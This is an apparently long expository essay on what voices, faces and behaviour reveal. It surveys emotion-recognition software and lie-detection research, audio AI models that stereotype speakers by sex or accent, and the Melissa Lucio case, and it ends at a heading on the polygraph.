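Training a program on acted emotion can make it worse at recognizing some natural emotions. *Distilled HuBERT for Mobile Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) describes adding CREMA-D, a collection of acted speech, to a program's training data, then testing the program on recordings with quieter, more natural sadness. Its overall score improved, but it confused sadness with neutral speech more often, apparently because it had learned to associate sadness with theatrical delivery. Such a program could miss the sadness of a caller who speaks in an ordinary, flat voice.

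Accuracy usually falls when a system is used with a new language, accent or microphone. In Thai, pitch distinguishes one word from another, so a rise that signals surprise in English may just be part of a word. People also carry the intonation of their first language into a second, which a system trained on native speakers can misclassify as emotion. A telephone line cuts off high frequencies, and background noise hides quiet changes in the voice.

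To measure the loss, researchers train a system on one collection and test it on another. *Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking* (2025) does this with acted collections in English, German, Spanish and Greek. The Greek one has about 600 clips by only five actors, so a network trained on it may learn those actors' habits. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) presents recordings of 200 actors, made in studios and over Zoom. It keeps the Zoom recordings out of training to test how well the models work on them.

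### Traits with a physical route to the voice

Some inferences from voices rest on known causes. Testosterone thickens the vocal folds at puberty, which lowers the pitch, so listeners can usually tell men from women. A longer vocal tract lowers the formants, so they indicate body size better than pitch does, although people tend to rely on pitch. Ageing changes the folds and the muscles that control them. Growths on the folds can stop them from closing properly and make a voice hoarse, and Parkinson's disease often makes speech quiet and flat.

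When an illness has a physical effect on the voice, researchers know what to look for, and a doctor can check the answer by examining the patient. The diagnosis can still be wrong, since a cold or a night of shouting also makes people hoarse. Personality has no such well-established physical link to the voice. Stern and colleagues suggest that testosterone might affect both pitch and dominance, or that anxious people might tense their vocal folds in company, but they tested neither idea. Researchers had also proposed that testosterone links men's pitch to their trustworthiness, but Schild and colleagues then found no general relationship between the two. Tension is also a poor sign of dishonesty, which is a problem for the voice stress analysers sold as lie detectors.

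### AI models that respond to the speaker's voice

Older voice assistants turned speech into text before a language model processed it, so the model received only the words. Many newer models process the sound directly, so their responses can vary with the speaker's sex, accent or voice quality. In 2025 and 2026 several teams tested whether this happens when the words stay the same.

Holtermann, Bui and colleagues matched recordings of men and women by wording, accent, length and age range in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026). They asked eight models which of two terms better described the speaker, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", and "logical" or "emotional". Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the strongest bias. Its odds of choosing the stereotypically male job were about 1.9 times as high for men as for women. If it had no overall preference between the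 jobs, it would choose the male one for 58% of men and 42% of women. With written text and a male or female name instead of a voice, the ratio was about 1.3. Three of the eight models showed no significant bias.

The models that were best at recognising a speaker's sex also stereotyped most, but the comparison covers only seven models, and the better ones were generally larger and differed in other ways too. Holtermann and colleagues also found that artificially changing the pitch of a voice changed the answers, which is stronger evidence that the models were reacting to the sound. The job choices draw on the speaker's sex and give no further information about the individual, even if they reflect real employment statistics, which the team used to pick the job pairs. Those statistics also can't justify calling women emotional.

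Bias also appears in open-ended tasks, where the model isn't given a pair of stereotypes to choose between. In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models such tasks with recordings of human voices. One model, DeSTA, suggested cooking or yoga to women and hiking or martial arts to men. The team scored each task from 0, when both sexes get the same spread of answers, to 100, when the answers don't overlap.

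| Task | Average score, men against women |
|---|---|
| Suggesting hobbies | 14.0 |
| Writing a story about the speaker | 12.1 |
| Profiling a shopper | 10.6 |
| Casting an actor | 6.1 |
| Reviewing a job candidate | 1.9 |

DeSTA scored 46 on hobbies. According to the paper, this means the two groups' answers barely overlap, but a score of 46 on this scale means that 54% of them do. Differences between the sexes were statistically significant in 53 of 60 combinations of model and task, compared with 19 of 60 for differences between accents in the main accent test.

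The low score for reviewing candidates is less reassuring than it looks, because the recordings used to compare men and women were actors' neutral sentences, which gave the models little to assess as interview answers. Lameris, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Phonation*, used statements written for a job interview and found differences. They generated speech in 148 voices and made breathy and creaky versions of each recording, keeping the pitch and timing the same. When the speaker was a woman, a small model, LFM2-Audio, gave answers that another AI model rated lower on salary and leadership. Its answers to breathy and creaky voices also scored lower on most interview ratings. An emotion classifier tested on some of the same recordings labelled breathy voices calm more often and women's voices fearful more often.

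Lameris and colleagues dropped OpenAI's speech system from the study because it called every speaker male, which they took as a sign that it was insensitive to voices. That inference may have been premature, because a model can respond to a feature it can't identify. Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, asked three models to identify six English accents, and 171 of the 180 answers were "Mainstream US English". Yet the models' advice seemed to vary with accent. Answers to Eastern European women averaged 3.15 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 3.62 for southern British women. The tone stayed polite, and the less helpful answers were mostly short and generic.

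This last result is tentative. Accent had no significant effect on the helpfulness scores overall. However, 18 human raters who didn't know which accent had prompted each answer ranked the answers to Eastern European speakers significantly lower than those to Americans. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues cloned the voices of only one man and one woman for each accent, so the models may have been reacting to those particular voices. All the models in these four studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

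## Recognising emotions from facial movements

Software that recognises emotions from faces attempts what Lavater called pathognomy. It measures facial movements in a photograph or video and reports a passing state, usually as scores for six or seven emotions. In 2005 one such program rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). That rating can't be checked against what the sitter felt. Researchers could ask living people, but many of the picture collections used to develop the software don't record what the people pictured felt.

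### From muscle movements to scores

The program first finds the face and marks landmarks on it, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. Developers then have two options.

A program can describe facial movements before interpreting them. The standard vocabulary for this is the *Facial Action Coding System* (FACS), which the American psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It breaks expressions into numbered *action units*, each the visible effect of one muscle or a small group of muscles. Unit 4 lowers the eyebrows, unit 6 raises the cheeks and unit 12 pulls the corners of the lips. Trained people can code a video by hand, but this takes a long time. Software estimates the strength of each unit in every frame. Further rules match combinations of units to emotions. For example, units 6 and 12 together count as joy.

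A second person can check the action units by coding the same video, but the rules for inferring emotions from them are harder to check, and experts disagree about them. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) lists several published versions of the angry face. One combines units 4 (lowered brows), 5 (raised upper eyelids), 7 (tightened lids) and 23 (tightened lips). Another team's core pattern across several cultures contains only units 4 and 7, which someone squinting into the sun may well produce.

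The other option is to skip the muscles and train a neural network directly on labelled pictures. Such a network typically produces a raw number z for each emotion and converts these numbers into shares. The share for emotion k is

e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n)),

where n is the number of emotions on the list. The shares always add up to 100%, so a face that expresses none of the listed emotions still gets a full set of scores, unless "neutral" is on the list. A score of 83% for happiness doesn't measure how happy someone is. It reflects how closely the picture resembles the pictures that people had labelled "happy".

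### Where the labels come from

Many of the labels describe posed expressions. Northeastern Global News' *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* describes the usual method. Researchers asked ordinary people or amateur actors what expression they would make in response to a bare prompt, such as that a cousin had just died and they felt very sad. This encourages people to produce stereotypes, such as a frown for sadness, so a program trained on the results learns how people think sadness should look.

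When Barrett and other researchers used photographs of professional actors instead, the faces varied much more (*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*). But actors are still performing, and the posed expressions may be rare outside laboratories. Even babies, whom adults tend to address with lively faces, rarely see the exaggerated versions, according to KU News' *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research*.

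Other labels are guesses by people who look at the pictures. Stahelski, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Facial Expressions and Emotion Labels Are Separate Initiators of Trait Inferences*, point out that Ekman and Friesen named the six classic expressions after the emotion that most participants chose, so the names leave out the minority's answers. In very early research, some people called scowling faces disgusted rather than angry, but most later studies treated the scowl simply as the angry face.

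A high accuracy figure therefore often means that the program agrees with the annotators, as in much of the work on emotion in speech. Suppose a program has a published accuracy of 90% because it matches the annotators' labels for 90% of pictures, but those labels match what people felt for only 60%. The program could then be right about the feelings in as few as 50% of the pictures, if the annotators are right whenever the two disagree, or as many as 70%, if the program is.

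### Two theories of emotion

The software makes most sense if *basic emotion theory* is right. Charles Darwin argued in the nineteenth century that all humans show emotion in similar ways. *Facial Expressions and Self-Reported Emotions When Viewing Nature Images* recounts that Ekman later showed pictures of faces to people in Western and Eastern cultures and found high agreement about which emotion words fitted the faces. He concluded that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise are common to all cultures and easy to recognise in a face.

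According to basic emotion theory, each emotion has a prototype, a typical set of facial movements around which real expressions vary, so people don't always scowl when they are angry. One angry person may tighten the lips without moving the brows, while another also opens the mouth. Larger departures occur for other reasons. People suppress their anger or follow *display rules*, the customs about who may show which feelings to whom, and cultures may also have something like facial accents. The prototype is still supposed to be specific enough for an observer to identify the emotion from it.

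The *constructionist* view, whose best-known advocate is the Northeastern University psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, treats "anger" as the name of a varied category. On this view, the brain constructs each instance to suit the moment, using past experience and the situation, and the face moves in whatever way is useful. An angry person may scowl at an obstacle but smile at an obstructive official, because a smile is more likely to work. Basic emotion theorists would say that the smile hides the expression of anger, while constructionists count it as one of the ways in which people express anger.

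The two sides disagree less about the facts than this contrast suggests. Dacher Keltner, a leading defender of the basic emotion approach, and Daniel Cordaro wrote in 2017 that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between particular facial movements and every experience of an emotion. The two sides still dispute how much expressions vary, why they vary, and whether they are regular enough for an observer to use.

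### How often angry people scowl

For the 2019 review, Barrett and four colleagues from different fields examined more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. To judge whether an expression could serve as a diagnostic sign of an emotion, they asked whether people usually make the expression when they have the emotion (reliability) and seldom make it otherwise (specificity). They also asked whether findings hold across situations and cultures.

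Barrett and colleagues concluded that people smile when happy, frown when sad and scowl when angry more often than expected by chance. But they also found that how people showed an emotion varied substantially across cultures, situations and even people in the same situation. The same expression also went with different emotions, and a scowl often communicated something other than an emotion, such as concentration.

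Reports differ on how often angry people scowl. Barrett put the figure at approximately 25% in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019). InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a Ukrainian report on Barrett's more recent work, gives 35% for Western studies. *Professional actors demonstrate variability* describes a separate meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, which covered all six emotions. On average, the predicted expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes. Its presence correlated at 0.31 with measures of the emotion, which accounts for about 10% of the variance.

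If the classic expressions appear in 22% of episodes, a program that detects them perfectly will still miss the other 78%. To do better, it would have to use other signs, such as words or the situation.

A low figure for reliability doesn't show how often a scowl means anger, because that also depends on how often people are angry and how often they scowl for other reasons, such as reading small print. If people are angry 5% of the time, scowl in 35% of those moments and scowl in 5% of the rest, a scowling person is angry 27% of the time. For that figure to reach 90%, people would have to scowl in only about 0.2% of the moments when they are not angry. People sitting in a lecture hall or driving on a motorway at sunset probably scowl more often than that without being angry.

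Defenders of basic emotions reply that their theory predicts the missing expressions, since people hide feelings and facial muscles vary from person to person. Measurement error also hides some expressions. This reply may be enough to defend the theory, but it does little to support the software. Whichever theory is right, software analysing video of a shop assistant can't distinguish a calm person from an angry one who hides it because the job requires it.

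Keltner has also defended a less rigid version. Cowen and Keltner (2021), in *Semantic Space Theory*, contrast their approach with both basic emotion theory and constructionism. They propose looking beyond the traditional six emotions and using data to establish how many distinct patterns of expression there are, which concepts describe them best and whether sharp boundaries separate them. If they are right, faces carry more systematic information than studies of six emotions can detect, but a product that sorts every face into six categories would still be using the wrong ones.

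Each side may also be right about a different part of the problem. The forum post *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* proposes that the brainstem and hypothalamus produce some innate behaviours, while people use the cortex to learn their concepts of emotion. If so, a facial reaction could be inborn even though no single emotion word matches it everywhere. I find this plausible, but the post only offers a theory of the brain and does not test the software.

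A Texas court sentenced Melissa Lucio to death in 2008 after a Texas Ranger testified that her lowered head and averted gaze showed guilt. InternetUA credits Barrett and colleagues' conclusions with helping to stop her execution in 2022. In 2026 an appeals court refused to overturn the conviction.

### Why machine learning has not settled the dispute

Some scientists hoped that machine learning would show which theory was right. In a 2026 review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Barrett and colleagues examined machine learning studies from both camps. They found, according to InternetUA's summary, that the models had only reproduced the assumptions and examples their makers put into them. The studies therefore couldn't show which theory was right.

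Barrett is on the constructionist side of the dispute, but the review's criticism applies to constructionist models too, and its reasoning is sound. If researchers train a network on pictures with six labels, it will sort pictures into six categories. Its success shows that the labels correspond to some visible difference, which would also be true if the researchers had used four labels or twenty. Both camps can therefore train accurate classifiers on their own data and take the results as support.

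Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization*, had already asked whether classifiers trained with emotion labels can reveal the ground truth about psychological categories. They compared these classifiers with unsupervised methods, which group measurements without using the labels. Unsupervised methods are a better way to find out whether the categories are in the data, but they still involve assumptions, because researchers choose what to measure and often how many groups to look for.

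Other researchers are more hopeful. The review *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* (2025) argues that recordings of natural behaviour that combine several kinds of signal can bring progress. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers test the same varied data under different theories, and include voice, words and context. Even so, someone must decide what the people in the recordings felt, and asking them is slow and imperfect.

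### Whose expressions the software misreads

Errors are more common for some groups than for others. In 2018 Lauren Rhue ran official portraits of professional basketball players through two commercial systems. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than White players even when they smiled to the same degree. Microsoft's system rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as the smiles widened. Nobody recorded what the players felt, so the study could measure differences in scores but not error rates. Still, it's hard to see why Black players posing for official portraits would be angrier than White players with the same smile.

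In 2019 and again in 2020, Eugenia Kim and colleagues tested four commercial systems on labelled expressions of people of different ages. All four were most accurate for young adults and least accurate for older adults. The expressions were posed, so these differences appeared even under easy test conditions.

Illness can change the scores too. In *Automated analysis of facial emotions in subjects with cognitive impairment* (Clifford, 2022), software analysed the faces of 493 people as they watched images during a memory test. It scored those with cognitive impairment as showing less positive and more negative emotion than the others. This difference was largely independent of mood, which suggests that the impaired people did not simply feel worse. The study presents the analysis as a possible screening tool for cognitive impairment. In a care home, the same software might score a contented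 resident with dementia as unhappy.

The available evidence on culture is more about people's expressions than about products' error rates. Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* notes that a wide-eyed, gasping face, which Western researchers label as fear, is a symbol of aggression in Melanesian culture. East Asians also seem to represent the intensity of an emotion with movements around the eyes more than Westerners do. A program trained on Western labels couldn't learn either fact. Adding more Melanesian faces to its training data wouldn't help if annotators still labelled the gasping ones as afraid.

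### What companies have sold

In 2018 Microsoft sold an emotion service that returned scores for anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, as well as a neutral score. Barrett and colleagues quote its website, which described these emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". They also name Affectiva, a company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, among the firms that claimed to detect emotions automatically.

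In June 2022, Microsoft announced that its Face service would stop inferring emotional states, citing the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are and doubts about whether such inferences hold across regions and groups of people. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had a year to stop using the feature. Microsoft still saw a use for the technology in accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

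Other companies carried on. Smart Eye, a Swedish maker of driver-monitoring systems, bought Affectiva in 2021. Affectiva's software also runs inside iMotions, a research package that psychologists use to analyse video. In 2020 a Canon subsidiary in Beijing fitted its office with doors that opened when a camera detected a smile. By late 2026, according to InternetUA, organisations were using emotion recognition in recruitment, therapy and the care of people who cannot speak. Suppliers have also marketed it to call centres, schools and shops, though EU law now largely forbids its use at work and in education.

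These uses depend on the disputed science to different degrees. A car can warn a driver whose eyelids keep closing without a theory of emotion, because closed eyes are dangerous whatever the driver feels. The Beijing doors needed only to detect a smile, and they opened for miserable employees who faked one. But if a system reports that a customer is frustrated or a pupil is interested, its seller needs evidence that people with that result usually feel that way.

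There is little evidence for the classroom version. *Artificial intelligence analysis of facial movements and satisfaction in online medical lectures* compared students' satisfaction with the time they spent making each of seven movements. One group of 39 attended live and another 39 watched at other times. Only one of the fourteen possible relationships was statistically significant, with students in the live group who blinked for longer being more satisfied. With fourteen tests, one such result could easily be due to chance. Smiling did not reliably show who liked the lecture and, if anything, went with lower satisfaction in the live group.

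### Judging a marriage from one minute of video

In December 2026 several outlets reported that AI could spot unhappy couples. One article, StudyFinds' *AI Facial Tracking Could Help Spot Troubled Marriages, Study Finds* (2026), was based on *Characterizing multidimensional facial synchrony for relationship quality detection* by Fora, Miville and colleagues (2026), which had appeared in October. The study reused videos from 2015 to 2017 in which about 150 couples discussed personal topics in a laboratory. The cameras had not been set up for face tracking, and only 27 couples had at least a minute in which the software could follow both faces at once. Fora and colleagues analysed one minute of video from each of these couples.

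Affectiva's software measured 20 action units in each face 25 times a second. The researchers then calculated how much the partners' movements went together in overlapping windows, for which the best length was 40 seconds. For smiles, for example, they multiplied the strength of the husband's smile by the strength of the wife's in each frame and added up the results over the window. Six windows and 20 action units gave 120 numbers per couple. The researchers reduced these to a point on a two-dimensional map and used an algorithm to divide the points into two groups.

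Fora and colleagues call the score synchrony, but it also rises when both partners move their faces more. If a husband and wife each hold a smile of strength 50 for all 1,000 frames of a window, they score 2.5 million, even though neither responds to the other. A couple who smile at the same strength for the same 500 frames and stop together score only 1.25 million, despite their perfect timing. The groups may therefore partly reflect how expressive people are, or how often the software classified their eyes as closed, since some of the happier couples had notably high scores for eye closure.

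The grouping algorithm didn't use the couples' answers about their marriages, which avoids the problem of training on the labels. But it was set to find two groups and would have found two among any 27 couples. To interpret the groups, the researchers added up each couple's scores on a marriage-quality questionnaire, with a maximum of 90, and counted totals below 80 as "distressed/at-risk". They chose this cut-off partly by looking at the map. It is also very high, since two partners who each scored 39 out of 45 would count as distressed, although a clinical threshold for one person is 29 or below.

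Their headline result is a silhouette score of 0.80, compared with 0.46 for an older method. For each couple, this score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average distance to couples in the same group and b is the average distance to couples in the other. A high score means the groups are well separated, but they could still have nothing to do with happiness. Some of the happier couples formed their own group, while others lay among the unhappy ones. Prada (2026) writes in *Researchers Use AI Facial Tracking To Spot Unhappy Marriages* that at one point the software put half the happy couples in the wrong group.

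With that error rate, a couple whom the test flagged as unhappy might well be happy. Even on the generous assumption that the method catches every unhappy couple and wrongly flags half of the happy ones, only about two-thirds of the couples it flagged in the study, which had 14 unhappy couples and 13 happy ones, would be unhappy. If 20 couples in 100 were unhappy, it would flag those 20 and 40 of the other 80, so two out of three warnings would be false. Even these figures may be too favourable, because Fora and colleagues had no separate group of couples to test the method on. They call it a proof of concept and say it isn't ready for clinical use.

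The difference between groups of couples is quite likely real. *The dance of smiles* (2024) compared 31 couples seeking treatment with 30 who were not distressed, a clearer distinction than a cut-off of 80 out of 90. Each couple had four six-minute conversations, and the non-distressed couples smiled in synchrony more. A counsellor could reasonably take an interest in that average, but to tell a particular couple that their marriage is in trouble, the counsellor would also need to know how much the two groups overlap and whether the couple would get the same result on a different evening.

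## Whether lies show in the face, voice or body

Anyone who claims to see a lie assumes that lying changes how people look or sound, and that telling the truth under pressure doesn't change them in the same way. Researchers have proposed several reasons why the first assumption might hold. The second is weaker, because an honest person who fears not being believed can behave much like a liar.

### Three theories of how liars give themselves away

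According to the oldest theory, liars feel guilt, excitement or fear of discovery, and this *arousal* makes their hearts beat faster, raises the pitch of their voices and makes them fidget. But innocent suspects can be afraid too, and many liars feel calm. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, argue that people picture liars as tormented by guilt, although they excuse their own lies easily and tell most of them without much anxiety.

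Ekman and Friesen, who later created the Facial Action Coding System, proposed a more specific theory in 1969, that emotions a liar tries to hide *leak* out through the body. They argued that people control their faces best, because others watch and respond to them, and their legs and feet least. Ekman also argued that a hidden emotion can escape through the face as a *microexpression*, an involuntary expression that lasts a fraction of a second. Even if he is right, a microexpression reveals only the emotion, not why the person is hiding it. An honest suspect may try to hide fear, or anger at the accusation, and leak it in the same way.

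The third theory is that lying takes *mental effort*. A liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent and watch whether the listener believes it, which might cause pauses, fewer gestures and less blinking. But an honest person may pause just as long while remembering a date or speaking a second language, and a rehearsed liar may find lying easy. In *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar*, Burgoon (2018) defends the related idea that liars with a lot at stake freeze at first, but accepts that fear, shame and the prospect of prison also make people keep still.

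Theories based on arousal predict that liars will fidget, while theories based on mental effort predict that they will keep still. Each could be right about some liars, but an investigator who accepts both can treat almost any behaviour as suspicious. The physiognomist who misjudged Socrates could explain away the mistake in much the same way.

### How rare microexpressions are

In 2008, the psychologists Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke showed people sad, frightening and happy pictures and asked them to respond with either a genuine or a false expression. They then examined the recordings frame by frame. Microexpressions appeared in only 2% of about 700 expressions. According to Scientific American's *Humans Are Pretty Lousy Lie Detectors*, 22% of the participants showed them. An officer looking for microexpressions would therefore miss most of the people who were hiding something.

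Ten Brinke and Porter also studied people, some of them lying, who made public appeals about their missing children. Burgoon reports that they found six microexpressions among the liars and eight among the genuine pleaders, so microexpressions did not separate the two groups. Longer expressions were more informative. The liars contracted the muscles associated with grief less often and showed more signs of happiness, which suggests that faces can reveal something about an extreme lie.

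Burgoon prefers a rival theory, but the evidence for it so far is mixed. In two experiments by her colleagues, guilty participants moved their faces less than innocent ones when they saw pictures related to the crime. In another experiment, software that measured faces and heads classified fewer than 56% of people correctly.

Matsumoto and Hwang (2018) reached the opposite conclusion about microexpressions in *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent*. They interviewed members of the public in a mock crime experiment and tested whether expressions of various durations distinguished liars from truth-tellers. Testing several durations raises the chance that one will appear to work by luck, so the result needs to be repeated with a duration fixed in advance. Both researchers worked for Humintell, a company that sells training in reading expressions. By 2018,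 the US government had trained airport officers to look for microexpressions, according to The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work*.

### Weak cues and poor judges

*Cues to Deception*, published by Bella DePaulo and colleagues in 2003, is the main review of the cues themselves. It covers 1,338 estimates of how much liars and truth-tellers differ on 158 cues, from blinking to the amount of detail in a story. The median difference was about 0.10 standard deviations. If liars' and truth-tellers' scores on a cue follow bell curves that far apart, an observer using the best cut-off will be right 52% of the time. For eye contact, which many people think liars avoid, the difference was 0.01. Even these figures may be too high. Timothy Luke argued in 2019 that selective publication and flexible analysis could explain much of the evidence for cues to deception.

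Bond and DePaulo combined results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges, to measure how well people detect lies. The judges saw, heard or read statements by strangers, with no training or equipment, and were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths. Much of that gap arises because judges tended to believe the statements, calling about 56% of them true.

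At these rates, most accusations would be false wherever lies are uncommon. If 50 of 1,000 statements were lies, typical judges would catch about 24 of them and wrongly label about 370 truthful statements as lies, so only 6% of their accusations would be correct.

People were least accurate with silent video, at 50.5%, compared with 53.0% for sound alone and 54.0% for video with sound. In 19 studies, professionals such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists were about as accurate as people without their experience who judged the same statements. Bond and DePaulo warn against treating an occasional score of 70% as a discovery, because such scores come from tests with few statements, where chance can easily produce them.

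Bond and DePaulo's results support the worry that frightened honest people look deceptive. Judges watching silent video believed 54% of speakers who had little reason to care about being believed, but only 47% of those with a strong reason to. The speakers' motivation had no such effect on judges who only heard them. These figures come from different studies, so other differences between the studies may contribute to the gap. Experiments that varied motivation directly also found that lies by motivated speakers were slightly easier to tell from truths. Still, Bond and DePaulo conclude that people who badly want to be believed look deceptive whether or not they are lying.

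People might be poor at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because there are few good signs to find. Hartwig and Bond compared these explanations in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), which combined four meta-analyses, and concluded that the main problem was that the signs are weak. If so, teaching officers better cues won't help them much.

### Melissa Lucio's posture

Melissa Lucio's two-year-old daughter, Mariah, died of a head injury in 2007. A Texas Ranger read Lucio's bowed head and averted gaze as guilt. Lucio said Mariah had fallen down a flight of stairs. Prosecutors said Lucio had beaten the girl and pointed to the bruises on her body, and a Texas jury convicted Lucio of killing Mariah. The research on eye contact does not support the Ranger's reading, and a mother whose child has just died has reasons to look at the floor even if she is innocent.

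The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals halted Lucio's execution in 2022, two days before it was scheduled, and ordered a review. In 2024 her trial judge, Arturo Nelson, found her "actually innocent". According to ABC News' *Texas appeals court rejects ruling of innocence for woman on death row* (2026), he also found that prosecutors had presented false testimony and suppressed evidence, and that new scientific evidence contradicted their case.

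On 24 September 2026, the appeals court rejected his findings by five votes to four. The majority wrote that they "exclusively reflect Applicant's interpretation of the evidence and are often unsupported" (quoted in Runnels, 2026, *Lower court's findings on Melissa Lucio's innocence struck down*). The court also ruled that Lucio had not shown that prosecutors withheld evidence that could have changed the outcome (Ardary, 2026, *Texas court rejects death row inmate Melissa Lucio's bid for new trial*). Judge David Newell, who dissented, objected that prosecutors had admitted withholding material evidence. Lucio remains on death row, and her lawyers plan to appeal to the federal courts. Her posture can't show whether abuse or a fall caused Mariah's injuries, which has been the central question in her appeal.

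### Listening to what people say

Words give better evidence of lying than faces do. In the experiments that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, people judged lies more accurately from a written transcript than from silent video. DePaulo and colleagues found that liars gave less detail than truth-tellers by about 0.30 standard deviations, three times the difference for a typical cue. Researchers have developed checklists for scoring statements on such features, including descriptions of sights and sounds, which people may report more often when they remember a real event.

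Aldert Vrij, a psychologist at the University of Portsmouth in England, has promoted questioning methods meant to increase the differences between liars and truth-tellers. An interviewer may ask for the story in reverse order, encourage the person to say more, or ask something a liar is unlikely to have prepared for, such as where everyone sat at the restaurant. Someone who was there can answer from memory, while a liar has to invent an answer and remember it. In 2017, Vrij, Ronald Fisher and Hartmut Blank combined experiments on these methods and reported 71% accuracy in telling lies from truth, compared with 56% for standard interviews.

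Timothy Levine and colleagues re-examined the same evidence a year later and disputed the conclusion. Some experiments use a statistical formula instead of a human judge to sort the statements. A formula fitted to a few dozen statements and tested on the same ones will look more accurate than it is. Most participants also lie because experimenters asked them to, and they have little to lose.

The methods can also fail honest people. Telling a story backwards is hard for anyone who is exhausted, grieving or speaking through an interpreter. A liar, meanwhile, can use details from a real evening in another week. Asking for details still has an advantage over watching someone's hands, because investigators can check details, for example by going to the restaurant a suspect named and asking the waiter.

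### What software learns from courtroom videos

Machine learning researchers hope that software will find combinations of cues that people miss. To train it, they need recordings of people known to be lying or telling the truth, which are hard to get. One widely used collection has only 121 clips from courtroom trials, 61 labelled deceptive and 60 truthful. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) explains that clips were labelled deceptive after a guilty verdict and truthful after an acquittal or exoneration.

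These labels, like the convictions used in studies of faces, may partly reflect how the speakers came across to the jury. Under this rule, Lucio's account of the fall would count as a lie because a jury convicted her, and would be relabeled as true if a court exonerated her.

Some people also appear in more than one clip. If researchers divide the clips at random between training and testing, the same speaker can end up in both parts. A network can then score well by recognising a face, voice or courtroom from a training clip with the same label. To prevent this, researchers have to keep all of a speaker's clips in the same group. Miah and colleagues used four "stratified" groups, each with a similar mix of lies and truths, but stratifying doesn't ensure that a speaker's clips stay in one group.

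They trained several networks on this collection and on a second one, MU3D, in which volunteers described people they liked or disliked, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Their best network for silent video was right about 82% of the courtroom clips but only 54% of the MU3D clips, even though they trained it afresh on MU3D. It is even harder for a program to detect lies in a new setting without retraining.

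Miah and colleagues suggest that the volunteers had prepared their lies and could hide the signs, while people in court could not. This is possible, but the courtroom score may also depend partly on who is speaking. Each volunteer in MU3D both lied and told the truth, so a network can't improve its score there by recognising the speaker. The courtroom score, based on 121 clips, also has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

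### Language models as lie detectors

Miah and colleagues tested general AI models on the same collections. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given only the transcripts and a few labelled examples, correctly classified 80% of the courtroom clips and 56% of the MU3D clips. The trial recordings were public, so its training data may have included some of the verdicts. Models given the video without a transcript did no better than guessing on either collection.

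The paper doesn't report separate accuracies for lies and truths, but readers can calculate them from its other scores. For each label, the F1 score is 2c/(2c + e), where c is the number of clips with that label that the model got right and e is its total number of errors. The published F1 score matches the average of the scores for the two labels. Combined with the overall accuracy, it gives the two counts of correct answers, but usually not which count is for lies and which is for truths.

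| Model, watching silent video | Collection | Overall accuracy | Correct on one kind | Correct on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Courtroom | 52% | 55 of about 60 | 8 of about 60 |
| Qwen2-VL | Courtroom | 51% | 59 of about 60 | 3 of about 60 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | MU3D | 50% | 160 of 160 | 0 of 160 |
| Qwen2-VL | MU3D | 50% | 147 of 160 | 14 of 160 |

These models gave nearly everyone the same answer. GPT-4o's scores on the MU3D transcripts imply a smaller imbalance, roughly 76% correct on one kind of statement and 36% on the other.

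For one test, the figures also show that the model leaned towards judging clips to be lies. Meta's Llama 3.1 received the courtroom transcripts with descriptions of the speakers' gestures and expressions, but no labelled examples. It got 61 clips of one kind right, and only the lies numbered 61, so it must have caught every lie. It recognised just one of the 60 truthful clips, so its 100% detection rate for lies would be misleading on its own.

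The models' explanations resembled psychological accounts of lying but were unreliable. Whenever Llama cited vagueness in judging an MU3D statement, it called the statement a lie, but 11 of those 16 statements were true. LLaVA-NeXT-Video described one woman as calm, with "minimal hand gestures", although human annotators had recorded complex hand movements. Some models can also miss microexpressions because they process too few video frames. Qwen2-VL's developers trained it on two frames per second, so an expression lasting a fifth of a second can fall between frames.

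All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can follow video much better. *DeceptionX* (2026) attributes models' false or superficial judgements to too little training on subtle cues such as microexpressions and trembling voices, and presents worked examples to teach a model to observe, think and summarise. This would help if the cues were reliable and the models were just missing them. But research on microexpressions suggests that a model could learn to spot every one and still be unable to tell a liar from an honest but frightened witness.

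## Lie detection products in police work, airports and borders

Lie detectors measure either the outward cues described in the previous section or bodily reactions that an observer can't see, such as changes in blood pressure. Researchers have studied the polygraph for about a century, so its record is a useful standard for judging newer products.

### The polygraph

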